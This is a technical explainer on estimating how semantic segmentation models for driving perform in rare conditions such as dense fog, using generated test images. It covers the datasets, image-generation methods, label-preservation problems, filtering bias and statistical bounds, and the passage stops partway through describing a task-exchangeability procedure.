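# Estimating how vision models perform in rare conditions from generated test images

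## What a generated test set is meant to estimate

A generated test set is a collection of labelled images of a condition for which real photographs are scarce or missing. Developers make these images by altering ordinary photographs or synthesising new ones, and use them only to evaluate a vision system, not to train it. They hope to learn from the results how the system would perform in real fog, floods or darkness.

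Suppose a model assigns every pixel in a photograph from a car's camera to a class such as road, person or car, a task known as semantic segmentation. Its developers trained it on clear-weather photographs and tested it on more of them. They now have to judge whether it will cope with dense fog, but they have no labelled photographs of dense fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, puts visibility at about 50 metres in dense fog, against 100 in moderate fog and 165 in light fog. Visibility here means the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value.

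### Why the real images are missing

Thick fog accounts for about 0.01% of typical driving in North America, according to Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, and even in foggy regions visibility falls below 50 metres at most 15 times a year. Fog is also rare in general driving datasets. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, checked by hand the 10,000 pixel-labelled images of one large dataset, BDD100K, and found 23 with fog. At that rate, a developer would have to search more than 200,000 images to collect 500 foggy ones.

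Going out to look for fog is also dangerous. Waymo's *A Fog Blog* (2021) cites US Department of Transportation figures of more than 38,700 crashes in fog each year, with over 600 deaths. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the American road-safety regulator, counts nine crashes, one fatal, in which Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, FSD, encountered glare, airborne obscurants or similar conditions. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes, and in each the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The regulator also suspects under-reporting because of limits in Tesla's data and labelling, so even a fleet of some 2.4 million vehicles has not produced a reliable count of failures. The inquiry was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*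 (2026).

Someone then has to label the photographs, which takes longer in bad weather. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) needed more than an hour and a half per image in clear weather. Sakaridis and colleagues needed 3.3 hours per image in bad weather, or roughly 13,000 hours for their 4,006 images. People cannot make out parts of a foggy photograph either, so Sakaridis and colleagues' annotators first labelled only what they could identify beyond question, then used the video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place to fill in the rest.

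Fog is relatively easy to record, since a team with a car can wait for it. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) generated images of flooded streets and streets with a building on fire, which nobody can plan a trip to record. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* that safety-critical systems often have to be tested before any operational data exist.

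### Cityscapes and ACDC

Much of the evidence on generated test sets rests on two collections of real photographs. One of them, Cityscapes, supplies the clear-weather images. It has 5,000 finely labelled street images from 27 cities, most of them German. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions needed their own datasets. Others have since added artificial weather to the Cityscapes images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, lists Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes among the resulting datasets.

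ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains 1,000 images of fog, 1,006 of night, 1,000 of rain and 1,000 of snow, all from Switzerland. Sakaridis and colleagues labelled them with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can train a model on Cityscapes and score it on ACDC. They can also add fog to Cityscapes scenes, score a model on the result, and compare that score with the model's score in ACDC's real fog. This check works only for conditions that somebody has already photographed, where developers need generated images least. Loiseau and colleagues could measure agreement for fog and night, but could only show pictures of the flooded street.

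The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, say "person", count the pixels that the model correctly marked as person (true positives, TP), those it marked wrongly (false positives, FP) and those it missed (false negatives, FN) over the whole test set. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

If a model marks 100 pixels as person, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 40 person pixels, its IoU for that class is 60/140, or 0.43. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers print it as a percentage.

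Sakaridis and colleagues took five models trained only on Cityscapes and scored them on ACDC:

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 0.464 | 0.290 | 0.526 | 0.433 |
| DeepLabv2 | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.445 | 0.402 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| DANet | 0.347 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.333 |
| HRNet | 0.384 | 0.206 | 0.448 | 0.351 |

HRNet had a published score of 0.804 on Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset, but scored less than half that in real fog. The published score was sound for clear weather, but a developer who used it to predict performance in fog would have badly overestimated the model.

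Not all of the drop is due to fog, however. ACDC was recorded in another country, with a GoPro instead of an automotive stereo camera, and it includes only the stretches of video where the bad weather was intense. HRNet reached 0.747 in fog after training on ACDC's own images, so the foggy images are still readable, and much of the drop came from the model being unfamiliar with them. A test set that adds fog to Cityscapes images reproduces only the part of the drop caused by fog.

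### Operating conditions and trigger conditions

An operating condition is a circumstance in which a system works, such as the weather (dense fog, for example), lighting, place or objects present. A trigger condition is, more specifically, a circumstance that can set off a failure in a system that is otherwise working as designed.

The idea comes from road-vehicle safety, where it is called a "triggering condition". Standard 21448 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault in the equipment. It defines a triggering condition as a condition of a scenario that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", where the reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to catch foreseeable misuse. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the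 highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and it activates an existing weakness, such as inaccurate perception. Several conditions may also build up gradually to the same effect.

Dense fog is therefore not necessarily a triggering condition by itself, but a pale van standing in it at 45 metres might be. ISO calls a circumstance a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can start the hazardous reaction. It lists injecting such conditions among the ways to test a system, and generated images are one means of doing so. When a model fails on a generated image, the developer has a candidate triggering condition, which a real photograph or a physical trial still has to confirm.

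### Held-out data

A source image is a real photograph, usually taken in ordinary conditions, that someone alters to produce a generated image. For example, Ruck and colleagues started with 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC and generated fog, rain, snow and night versions of each. The generated image usually keeps the source image's labels, which are assumed to remain correct.

Data are held out if developers don't use them to train the model or to make any choice while developing it. A validation set doesn't meet the second condition, because developers use it to choose among models or settings. They use a test set once, to estimate the performance of the model they chose. That model's validation score tends to be too high, because choosing the highest score favors models that benefited from random error. Suppose ten models all have a true mIoU of 0.70, and each validation score has an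 independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.73 on average, about 0.03 above the true value.

Cityscapes and ACDC are both designed to guard against this. Cityscapes has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images, with each city confined to one of the three groups. ACDC has 1,600 training, 406 validation and 2,000 test images, with no geographical overlap between groups. Neither dataset's test labels are public. A company that generates its own fog images also holds the labels, so only its own discipline stops it from repeatedly checking the score and adjusting the model.

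### Three targets

People use generated test sets for three purposes. One is to rank models, such as finding which of several candidates will do best in fog. Another is to rank conditions for one model, such as finding whether it will do worst in fog, at night or in snow, which helps them decide where to spend money on real data. The third is to estimate an absolute failure rate, such as how often a model will fail in fog.

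A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have failed, and both have to be defined. For example, the rate at which a model misses pedestrians within 40 metres depends on whether misses are counted per pedestrian or per kilometre. Neither rate can be calculated from mIoU. Cordts and colleagues warn that mIoU is biased towards objects that fill much of the picture, and a distant pedestrian fills very little of it. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on real fog, it scored 0.687 overall and 0.938 on road, but 0.535 on people.

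The table below gives invented failure rates for three models on generated and real images of fog.

| Model | Generated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 2% |
| B | 12% | 4% |
| C | 30% | 10% |

The generated set ranks the three models correctly but overstates each failure rate threefold. It therefore leads a developer who wants the best model to choose A, which is correct, but it leads one who may release any model that fails on fewer than 5% of images to reject all three, even though A and B qualify. If the generated fog had been too easy instead of too hard, the developer could have released an unsafe model even with a correct ranking.

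The real-synthetic gap is performance on real images minus performance on generated ones. In success rates, it is 98 − 94 = 4 points for A and 90 − 70 = 20 points for C, so adding the same number of points to every score would not correct the table. Dividing the failure rates on generated images by three would correct it, but finding that factor requires real fog images.

Generated tests can rank models correctly and still rank conditions wrongly. Suppose model A fails on 5% of real night images but only 4% of generated ones, because the artificial darkness is too mild. If it also fails on 2% of real fog images and 6% of generated ones, the generated tests make fog look harder than night, when night is actually harder. Comparing models within fog only requires that the flaws in the generated fog images don't favour one model over another, but comparing fog with night requires that the flaws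 in both sets of images have similar effects on the failure rate.

Real conditions have no fixed order of difficulty either. All five models in the ACDC table do worst at night and best in rain, but DeepLabv2 does worse in fog than in snow, while the other four do worse in snow. A ranking of conditions therefore depends on the model. It also depends on the severity mix (the proportions of mild, moderate and extreme cases), and ACDC's makers chose intense cases.

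Loiseau and colleagues are careful about which target they aim at: they conclude that synthetic data can help assess the *relative* robustness of models.

### Measuring agreement

Rank agreement is the extent to which generated and real tests put models, or conditions, in the same order. Studies usually report a correlation. If each model is plotted as a point, with its generated score on one axis and its real score on the other, the Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It ranges from 1 for a perfect rising line, through 0 for no linear relation, to −1 for a perfect falling line. It doesn't depend on where the line lies or how steeply it rises, so the correlation in the invented table is exactly 1 despite the threefold error.

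The Spearman rank correlation looks only at order. Replace each score by its rank, take the difference *d* between a model's two ranks, and, if there are no ties among the *n* models, compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the ACDC table, for example, the order from best to worst in real fog is RefineNet, DeepLabv3+, HRNet, DANet, DeepLabv2. At night, also on real images, DeepLabv2 moves from last to first and the others each drop one place. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The Pearson correlation is 0.26. With so few models, a single one can change the correlation substantially. Without DeepLabv2, the remaining four keep the same order in both conditions, so Spearman rises to 1, and Pearson rises to 0.94.

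Loiseau and colleagues tested 40 models, all trained only on Cityscapes. The models' clear-weather scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with their scores in ACDC's real fog, but less than 0.43 with their scores on ACDC's night images. An ordinary clear-weather test therefore already ranks models fairly well for fog, even though HRNet's clear-weather score was twice its fog score. A generated fog set improves on that ranking only if its scores correlate with real-fog scores at above 0.78.

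## How images of a missing condition are made and labelled

Because labelling is slow, developers usually start from a labelled photograph, change the weather in it and keep the labels. They can do this with a few lines of image processing, a physical model of fog, or a neural network that redraws the whole scene. The methods differ in what they require, how precisely a developer can set the condition's severity, and how well the old labels fit the new picture.

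### Rule-based corruption

A rule-based corruption applies a fixed operation, such as blur, noise or haze, to the source image. Ruck and colleagues tried two widely used software libraries, imgaug and albumentations, which imitate rain and snow by adding random noise, fog by changing the brightness, and night by applying a curve that darkens the image.

The developer needs only the source image and sets the severity with a number. Noise, for example, might have a standard deviation of 10, 20 or 40 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This makes tests easy to repeat, but the number measures how much the picture has changed, not how severe the weather is. Nobody can tell from it which noise level corresponds to a heavy shower, or whether level 3 of the artificial snow is as severe as level 3 of the artificial fog.

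The operation moves nothing in the scene, so the source image's labels still match every pixel. It also takes no account of what the scene contains. Ruck and colleagues used vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to judge the results. Real fog hides distant objects more than nearby ones, but according to one model's critique, albumentations had laid a uniform white layer over the picture, fading nearby objects about as much as distant buildings.

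### The fog equation

Physical models bring in distance. The standard equation for fog is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the colour of a pixel in the clear photograph and I is its colour in the foggy one. A is the airlight, the colour of the fog itself. The attenuation coefficient β measures how dense the fog is, and d is the distance in metres from the camera to the object. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, so J·t is the light that remains from the object, and A(1 − t) is daylight that the droplets scatter into the lens.

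Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = t(J − A), so fog multiplies an object's contrast with the fog behind it by t. At the limit of visibility, V, 5% of the contrast remains, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and β = 2.996/V. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) and *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) both use this conversion.

A visibility of 150 metres gives a β of about 0.02. For an object 100 metres away, t = exp(−0.02 × 100) = exp(−2), or 0.135, so about 13.5% of its light arrives. If a pedestrian at that distance wears a coat of brightness 40 in front of a wall of brightness 120, and the fog has brightness 200, the coat has a brightness of about 178 in the foggy image and the wall about 189. The difference between them falls from 80 to about 11. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, β is 0.06, and even a van 45 metres away keeps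 less than 7% of its contrast.

A developer can thus set severity in metres of visibility, which no other method in common use allows. However, the equation needs a distance for every pixel. Xie and colleagues trace the holes and sudden jumps in the artificial fog of Foggy Cityscapes to errors in its distance maps. Hahner and colleagues avoided such errors by adding fog to 25,000 computer-rendered street scenes, for which exact distances are available. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) starts from real photographs and uses a neural network to estimate the distances. Mohamed and Huang point out that methods relying on laser scanners often leave the far background clear because it lies beyond the scanner's range.

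Driving datasets also tend to record depth, measured straight ahead from the image plane, instead of distance along the line of sight. An object at a depth of 100 metres but 25 degrees off to the side is 110 metres away. With β at 0.02, 11% of its light should get through, but using depth gives 13.5%.

The airlight also causes problems. Hahner and colleagues' software takes it from a pixel in the sky, so a cloudless sky produces bluish fog. Mohamed and Huang estimate it only from regions more than 1,000 metres away and limit its brightness, basing the limits on more than 2,000 real photographs of fog. Their method therefore requires real fog photographs, although these do not need labels.

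The equation also leaves out several features of real foggy scenes. It assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere, although some developers add random patchiness. Xie and colleagues note that it ignores light that the surroundings reflect into the fog, and that it cannot represent street lamps and headlights, which makes it particularly unsuitable for night scenes. It describes only the light that reaches the camera, so it does not reproduce how sensor noise becomes more prominent in real photographs as fog thickens. It also leaves the contents of the street unchanged. Mohamed and Huang observe that real foggy scenes usually contain fewer vehicles and pedestrians, so adding fog to a busy clear-weather photograph produces an unusually crowded foggy street.

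Instead of using the equation, Xie and colleagues simulated how light travels through fog in 500 virtual driving scenes, with and without lamps, and then simulated the camera. They rendered each scene clear and at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, and took the labels from the virtual scene. To check the physics, they photographed a colour chart in a glass fog chamber 1.5 metres long and compared the pictures with simulated ones, which tests the colours but barely tests how a street looks.

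Every condition needs its own physical model, and nobody has a comparable one-line equation for a flooded street. Researchers have built models for rain and snow, but Loiseau and colleagues warn that such simulators require detailed knowledge of the condition and are very hard to design.

### Image-to-image networks

A neural network can learn what a condition looks like. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network turns clear photographs into, say, snowy ones, while another is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs of snow. Training them against each other improves both. The snowy version keeps the clear photograph's labels.

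Training a GAN to add snow requires real photographs of snow. Photographs of each scene in both clear and snowy weather would be ideal, but Mohamed and Huang explain that such pairs are scarce, so most researchers train on two unmatched collections. The snowy photographs need no labels, so a GAN can help a developer who has plenty of them but no money to label them, though not one who has no pictures of snow. The training photographs also determine what kind of snow the GAN produces, and one trained on ACDC's intense weather would presumably produce intense weather. Some GANs accept a separate setting for weather or lighting, but they must also learn it from examples.

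Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, tried to make images of adverse conditions without using real examples of them. They recorded drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, logged the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, and replayed the same drives in rain, in fog and at night. They trained a translation network on the resulting perfectly matched pairs, then applied it to real clear photographs. They meant the results for training, but a developer could make test images the same way. However, in the version that also used a diffusion model, they matched colours to 20 unlabelled real frames from each kind of weather.

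### Painting a scene from a label map

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step, while a written prompt guides what appears. Loiseau and colleagues made the scenes for their 40-model comparison with a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion and an add-on called ControlNet, which allows a label map to also guide the image.

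They trained the add-on only on Cityscapes' clear-weather photographs, paired with label maps and automatically written captions. To generate a foggy street, they took the label map of a Cityscapes validation image, added "in fog" to its caption, and ran 25 steps of noise removal. Each image took about four seconds on a consumer graphics card. They needed no fog images of their own because Stable Diffusion had already learned what fog looks like from its original training images. It had also learned what floods and burning buildings look like, so this method can produce images of conditions that GANs and physical models do not cover.

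The label map is made before the picture, so the developer doesn't have to label the picture afterwards, provided the model follows the map, which it doesn't always do. When Loiseau and colleagues used a larger version of Stable Diffusion, they had to balance the map's influence against the prompt's to get images that fitted both. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, compared Loiseau and colleagues' street scenes with their own edited photographs. They found that Loiseau and colleagues' method altered the layout of the street, and attributed this to the method using only a label map and text. A map that marks every car pixel as "car" also doesn't show where one parked car ends and the next begins, so the model may paint three cars or five, which matters to anyone counting missed cars.

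A prompt controls severity only as precisely as its wording allows. "In fog" specifies no visibility, and "in dense fog" is not much better. The image generator also changes the rest of the scene, including the cars and buildings, so a drop in the vision model's score relative to the source photograph is not due to fog alone.

### Editing by instruction

Newer image models can edit a photograph to follow a written instruction. Ruck and colleagues gave four commercial and open models instructions such as "Transform this image to show heavy rain with wet road surfaces". The developer doesn't need images of the condition, distance data or a training run. Judges in the study found most of the results far more realistic than rule-based ones. Roboticists use similar edits to change the objects or lighting in a robot's camera view.

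Severity again depends on wording, and Ruck and colleagues did not test how reliably a model produces the requested amount of rain or fog. The result can be extreme, as in some night scenes from the model Flux Kontext that came out almost or completely black. An edit can also have no effect. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows a sunny scene that stayed sunny after an edit meant to make it cloudy. Keeping such an image in the "cloudy" test set makes cloudy conditions look easier than they are.

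A developer can use a mask to confine an edit to one object. Yin and colleagues wanted to change the colour of a bus without altering its surroundings, but ordinary editing methods changed those too, a fault they call "edits leakage". Their own method uses the bus's label as a mask and restores the original content outside it at every step of noise removal. A mask can't confine a weather edit in this way, because weather such as fog covers the whole picture. For these edits they rely on features copied from the source image and on ControlNet to preserve the layout.

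To measure the effect of the diffusion model alone, they also passed the source images through it without any edit and scored 13 segmentation models on the reconstructions. On one dataset the average mIoU fell from 0.844 to 0.832. Because this drop comes from the reconstruction and not from a change in weather or colour, they compare each edited set with the reconstructions instead of the original photographs.

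Diffusion models can also add an unexpected object to a road scene by inpainting. Loiseau and colleagues picked a random square in a Cityscapes image, with sides between a quarter and half of the image's shorter side. They enlarged the square together with a border around it, replaced the inside with noise, and had the model fill it from the prompt "A photo of an [object]". Then they pasted the result back and ran a light extra pass to hide the seams. They used 42 objects, from armchairs to zebras. Another model, given the object's name, traced its outline, which became the new label. With this method the developer controls the object's size and position instead of the severity of a condition, but choosing the square at random can produce unrealistic sizes, such as a zebra smaller than a dog.

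| Method | What it needs | Control over severity | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based corruption | A labelled photograph | Exact, but not in units of weather | Source image |
| Fog equation | A labelled photograph, a distance for each pixel, the colour of the fog | Visibility in metres | Source image |
| Image-to-image network | Real images of the condition, though not their labels, or a simulator that can stand in for them | Mostly follows the training images | Source image |
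| Diffusion from a label map | A label map and a prompt | Wording | The map itself |
| Editing by instruction | A labelled photograph and an instruction | Wording | Source image, or new labelling |
| Inpainting | A labelled photograph and the name of an object | Size and position of the object | Automatic outline of the object; source image elsewhere |

### When the old labels no longer fit

All this reuse of labels depends on label preservation, the assumption that the labels remain correct when the image changes. A slight blur surely leaves them correct, but in other cases it is harder to tell.

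Suppose an edit covers a street with snow. The source labels still mark where the road meets the pavement, but the kerb is no longer visible. Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the source labels still hold in such cases. They defend the assumption by noting that ACDC's annotators also labelled what lay under the snow, with the help of clear photographs. That defence is only partly right. Sakaridis and colleagues report that annotators left about 15% of ACDC's pixels unlabelled when they had only the bad-weather photograph. Using the clear photographs and video, they labelled half of those, but the other 7.5% of all pixels remained unlabelled and are excluded from scoring. A generated set that keeps every source label includes such doubtful pixels in the score.

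This alone can create a real-synthetic gap. Suppose a model labels 90% of the clear pixels correctly but only 30% of the doubtful ones, and 7.5% of pixels are doubtful. Its accuracy on real images, which doesn't count the doubtful pixels, is 90%. On generated images that look exactly the same, every pixel counts, so its accuracy is 0.925 × 90 + 0.075 × 30, or 85.5%. Kerbs under snow are likely to be among the doubtful pixels. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ separately on each condition, and its IoU for pavement was 0.709 in snow and at least 0.759 in the other three. They attribute the lower score in snow to confusion between snowy road and snowy pavement.

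Simulated fog can also erase a labelled pedestrian from the image. At 100 metres, in fog with 50 metres' visibility, the transmission t is exp(−6), or about 0.0025. The difference of 80 brightness levels between coat and wall shrinks to 0.2 of a level, which is lost because an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. The label is still "person", so every model that works from the image alone will be scored as having missed the pedestrian.

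Whether it is fair to count a pedestrian hidden by fog as a miss depends on what the developer wants to know. A pedestrian that every model misses doesn't help rank the models, but the miss belongs in an estimate of how often a camera-only car fails to see people within 100 metres, because the pedestrian is really there. The developer can easily report results with and without the hidden pixels when the fog equation is used, because it gives t for each pixel and those below some threshold can be excluded. ACDC allows something similar for real images by providing a mask of the pixels whose labels changed after annotators consulted the clear view and the video. Giving an instruction to an image editor doesn't produce a per-pixel value like t.

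Worse, the editor may remove the object altogether. Ruck and colleagues describe an image in which Qwen, a model from Alibaba, added convincing fog to a street but deleted a black car on the left and a white van in the middle of the road. If the old labels are kept, a vision system that correctly detects neither vehicle is scored as having missed both. If the editor adds a car, a correct detection of it is scored as a false alarm.

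Such errors were uncommon in the best edits but accounted for most of their faults. Three judges each looked at 40 of Qwen's fog images, and three of the 120 verdicts were rejections, all for altered content. Qwen's snow images received nine rejections and the rain images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 received 22, almost all for the same reason. Almost none of the rejections of imgaug's images were for altered content.

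Other tests of editors found similar faults. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* includes a weather edit that moved vehicles and changed their colours, and *IntrinsicWeather* (2025) reports two editors that altered both the geometry of a scene and the colour of a car. Changing a car's colour rarely affects its label, but moving it by half a metre can make a pixel-by-pixel label wrong.

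A developer can also label the new image from scratch. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which adds camouflage to vehicles, used an automatic detector to find the vehicles in the edited images, took each vehicle's type from the source image, and had people correct false and missing detections. But an automatic labeller may fail in the condition being tested. In *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), Grounded-SAM, a standard labelling tool, missed trains in dense fog but found them after another model removed the fog. A test that used its labels from the foggy image would not penalise a vision system for missing the same trains.

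Having people compare the edited image with its source is safer, much as ACDC's annotators compared photographs taken in bad weather with ones taken in clear weather. The comparison should be easier with edited images, because an edited image should line up exactly with its source, while ACDC's paired photographs show only approximately the same view. ACDC's annotators had 20 minutes per image for their comparison.

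### Filtering, and what it throws away

Because generators make these mistakes, developers usually discard some of the output. In the camouflage study, people rejected images with invented vehicles, deformed outlines, unfinished areas, merged objects, or camouflage in physically impossible places. Loiseau and colleagues' curators kept 656 of 23,040 inpainted images, dropping those with mismatched colours or only part of an object, such as an animal's head.

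Software can do some of this work. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editing system for driving scenes, checks that a removed object is gone. It crops the image to where the object stood and uses a vision-language model to detect whether anything of that class is still visible. If nothing is, it compares the edges in the image before and after the edit, and keeps the edit only if it passes this check too. Ruck and colleagues' judges could also serve as a filter, since they are given the source image beside the edited one and must approve both the weather and how well the scene is preserved.

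Filters also reject good images, and not at random. When Ruck and colleagues showed their judges real photographs from ACDC, the judges rejected 8% of the snow images and 7% of the rain images. The researchers suspect that some of these showed light rain or patchy snow, though wrong labels in ACDC may have contributed. A filter that rejects drizzle for not looking rainy enough leaves a higher share of downpours, which makes the test set harder than real rain.

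Perhaps more often, a filter makes the test too easy. For their appearance edits, Yin and colleagues used only photographs whose largest object fills more than 20% of the frame, because simple scenes give cleaner results. The automatic detector in the camouflage study kept only vehicles that fill at least 5% of the image. In a full-HD frame, that is a square about 320 pixels on a side, far larger than a distant car. Neither rule is unreasonable for its purpose, but a developer who copied either one for a driving test would lose most of the distant pedestrians and vehicles, which are the hardest to see in fog.

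The risk is clearest when a vision model does the filtering. Yin and colleagues ran a segmentation model on their edited images and computed its loss at each pixel, which is −ln *p* if the model gives the correct class a probability of *p*. They discarded the label wherever the loss was more than twice, or less than half, the average for that class on real images. Suppose the average for cyclists is 0.5. If the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.1 for a cyclist in heavy rain, the loss is 2.3 and the cyclist is dropped from the test. The loss is the same whether the label is wrong because the edit erased the cyclist, or the label is right and the model failed. Yin and colleagues recognise that informative edits also raise the loss, and say they chose the factor of two to avoid filtering too much.

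Even a mild bias toward easy images lowers the estimated failure rate. If 100 of 1,000 valid images are hard, and a model fails on half of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 9.5%. If a filter wrongly discards half of the hard images and a tenth of the others, the measured rate falls to 7.6%.

Developers can look for this bias by running the filter on real photographs of a related condition, as Ruck and colleagues did, and checking which ones it rejects. They can also keep the discarded images and score the models on them. Loiseau and colleagues scored their 40 models on both the 656 selected images and the full 23,040, so readers can see how much the selection changed the result.

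## What statistics can guarantee with no real images, and with a few

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a car's vision model would fail in real dense fog, where failing might mean missing a pedestrian within 40 metres. The developer generates 500 images of dense fog, and the model fails on 30 of them, or 6%. This estimate could be wrong because 500 images are only a sample, some labels are wrong, generated fog doesn't look quite like real fog, or the test contains a different mixture of streets and fog densities from the one the car will meet.

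### Four errors in one estimate

To separate these errors, call the measured rate r̂ and imagine four other failure rates:

- r₁ is the rate over an unlimited supply of images from the same generator, with labels made in the same way.
- r₂ is the rate on those images with every label corrected.
- r₃ is the rate on real photographs of the same scenes in fog of the same density.
- r is the rate in the real fog that the car will meet in service.

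The total error is then

r̂ − r = (r̂ − r₁) + (r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r).

The four brackets are the sampling error, the label error, the appearance error and the mix error.

Model A in the invented table of failure rates failed on 6% of generated fog images and 2% of real ones. The developer sees only the 6%, which includes a four-point error that could have several causes. Bad luck in the sample could add 0.5 points, pedestrians that the editor erased but the labels kept could add 1.5, and testing with denser fog and busier streets than the car will meet could add 3. Generated fog that lacked sensor noise and was easier to see through could subtract 1.

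The errors can also cancel. If the streets in service were slightly harder than those in the test, making the mix error −1 instead of 3, the total error would be zero. That would be luck, and the errors might not cancel for the next model, which might react differently to the erased pedestrians or the missing noise.

People can reduce the label error by checking the images. A developer who knows how common mild and severe cases are can reduce the mix error by reweighting them. The appearance error is harder to deal with because measuring it requires real photographs. It can also change when the same generator supplied some of the model's training images.

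### More images shrink only the sampling error

If the model had failed on none of the 500 images, we could still put an upper bound on r₁. The probability of no failures in 500 independent images is (1 − r₁)^500, which is below 5% when r₁ exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. So 0.6% is a 95% upper bound on r₁. For n images without a failure the bound is roughly 3/n, so 5,000 images would lower it to 0.06%. But r₁ is the failure rate on further images from the same generator, so if the generator always makes the fog too thin, even 5,000 successes are no evidence of how the model performs in thick fog.

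The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. A developer who makes ten foggy versions of each of 50 street photographs has 500 images of only 50 streets. If the model always succeeds on all ten versions of a street or fails on all ten, the test is only as informative as one with 50 independent images, and the bound rises to 5.8%.

With 30 failures in 500 images, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 3.9% to 8.1%. With 3,000 failures in 50,000 images, it narrows to between 5.8% and 6.2%. Model A's real failure rate is 2%, which is outside both intervals, so the larger test only makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

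This also happens with synthetic data from an actual model. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) used answers that GPT-3.5 generated to imitate respondents to an American political survey. It calculated intervals for 33 average ratings as if the answers had come from people. The intervals should have contained the true average about 85% of the time, but did so only 3% of the time.

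Similar limits apply to any score between 0 and 1 that the developer averages over images. For 500 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average within about 0.06 of its expected value with 95% probability. The inequality doesn't apply directly to mIoU, which is calculated from pixels pooled over the whole test set, not by averaging a score for each image. The methods in the rest of this section are also easiest to apply to failure rates and other averages over images.

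### The total-variation bound

Inferring r from r₁ requires some link between generated and real images. One candidate is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), between P, the distribution of real labelled images of the condition, and Q, the distribution of generated ones. It is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the share of real images in the set and the share of generated images in it. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

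If the loss ℓ on each image lies between 0 and 1, then

|E_P[ℓ] − E_Q[ℓ]| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where E_P[ℓ] is the average loss on real images and E_Q[ℓ] the average loss on generated ones. When the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, this follows directly from the definition. The images on which the model fails form a set, the two averages are the shares of real and generated images in that set, and TV is at least as large as the difference between them. For losses in between, the same argument applies to the set of images whose loss exceeds some threshold, and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the result.

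If TV were 0.02, a model that fails on at most 0.6% of generated images would fail on at most 2.6% of real ones. That would be a very useful guarantee, but TV is usually close to 1 for images. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of generated images and 5% of real ones. TV is at least the difference between those shares, 0.90, so the bound allows a real failure rate of 90.6%. A faint regular pattern in the pixels is enough for such a classifier to work, even if the pattern doesn't affect whether the model detects a pedestrian.

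A developer without real images of the condition can't calculate the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images. With some real images, a classifier trained to tell the two apart can show that TV is large but not that it is small, because a better classifier might find differences that the first one missed. A distance that counted only differences in the model's own losses would ignore pixel patterns that don't affect those losses, but measuring it would still require running the model on real images of the condition.

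Tan and Zrnic point out that synthetic data can't support any conclusion about real data without an assumption that relates the two distributions. Without one, 30 failures on 500 generated images are compatible with any failure rate in real fog.

### Learning the gap from other conditions

Tan and Zrnic propose such an assumption. A developer with no real photographs of flooded streets may still have real photographs of rain, snow, fog and night. The developer can also generate images of each of these conditions, score the model on both sets and measure the real-synthetic gap. The developer can then use the four gaps to roughly estimate the gap for floods.

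*Task exchangeability* is the assumption that makes this rigorous. A task is one quantity to estimate in one setting, such as the model's success rate in snow. Tasks and their real datasets are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. The developer must therefore regard the five conditions as random draws from a larger population of conditions, with nothing known in advance that sets the new one apart. Its gap is then equally likely to hold any rank among the five, from smallest to largest.

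With T earlier conditions, the procedure is as follows:

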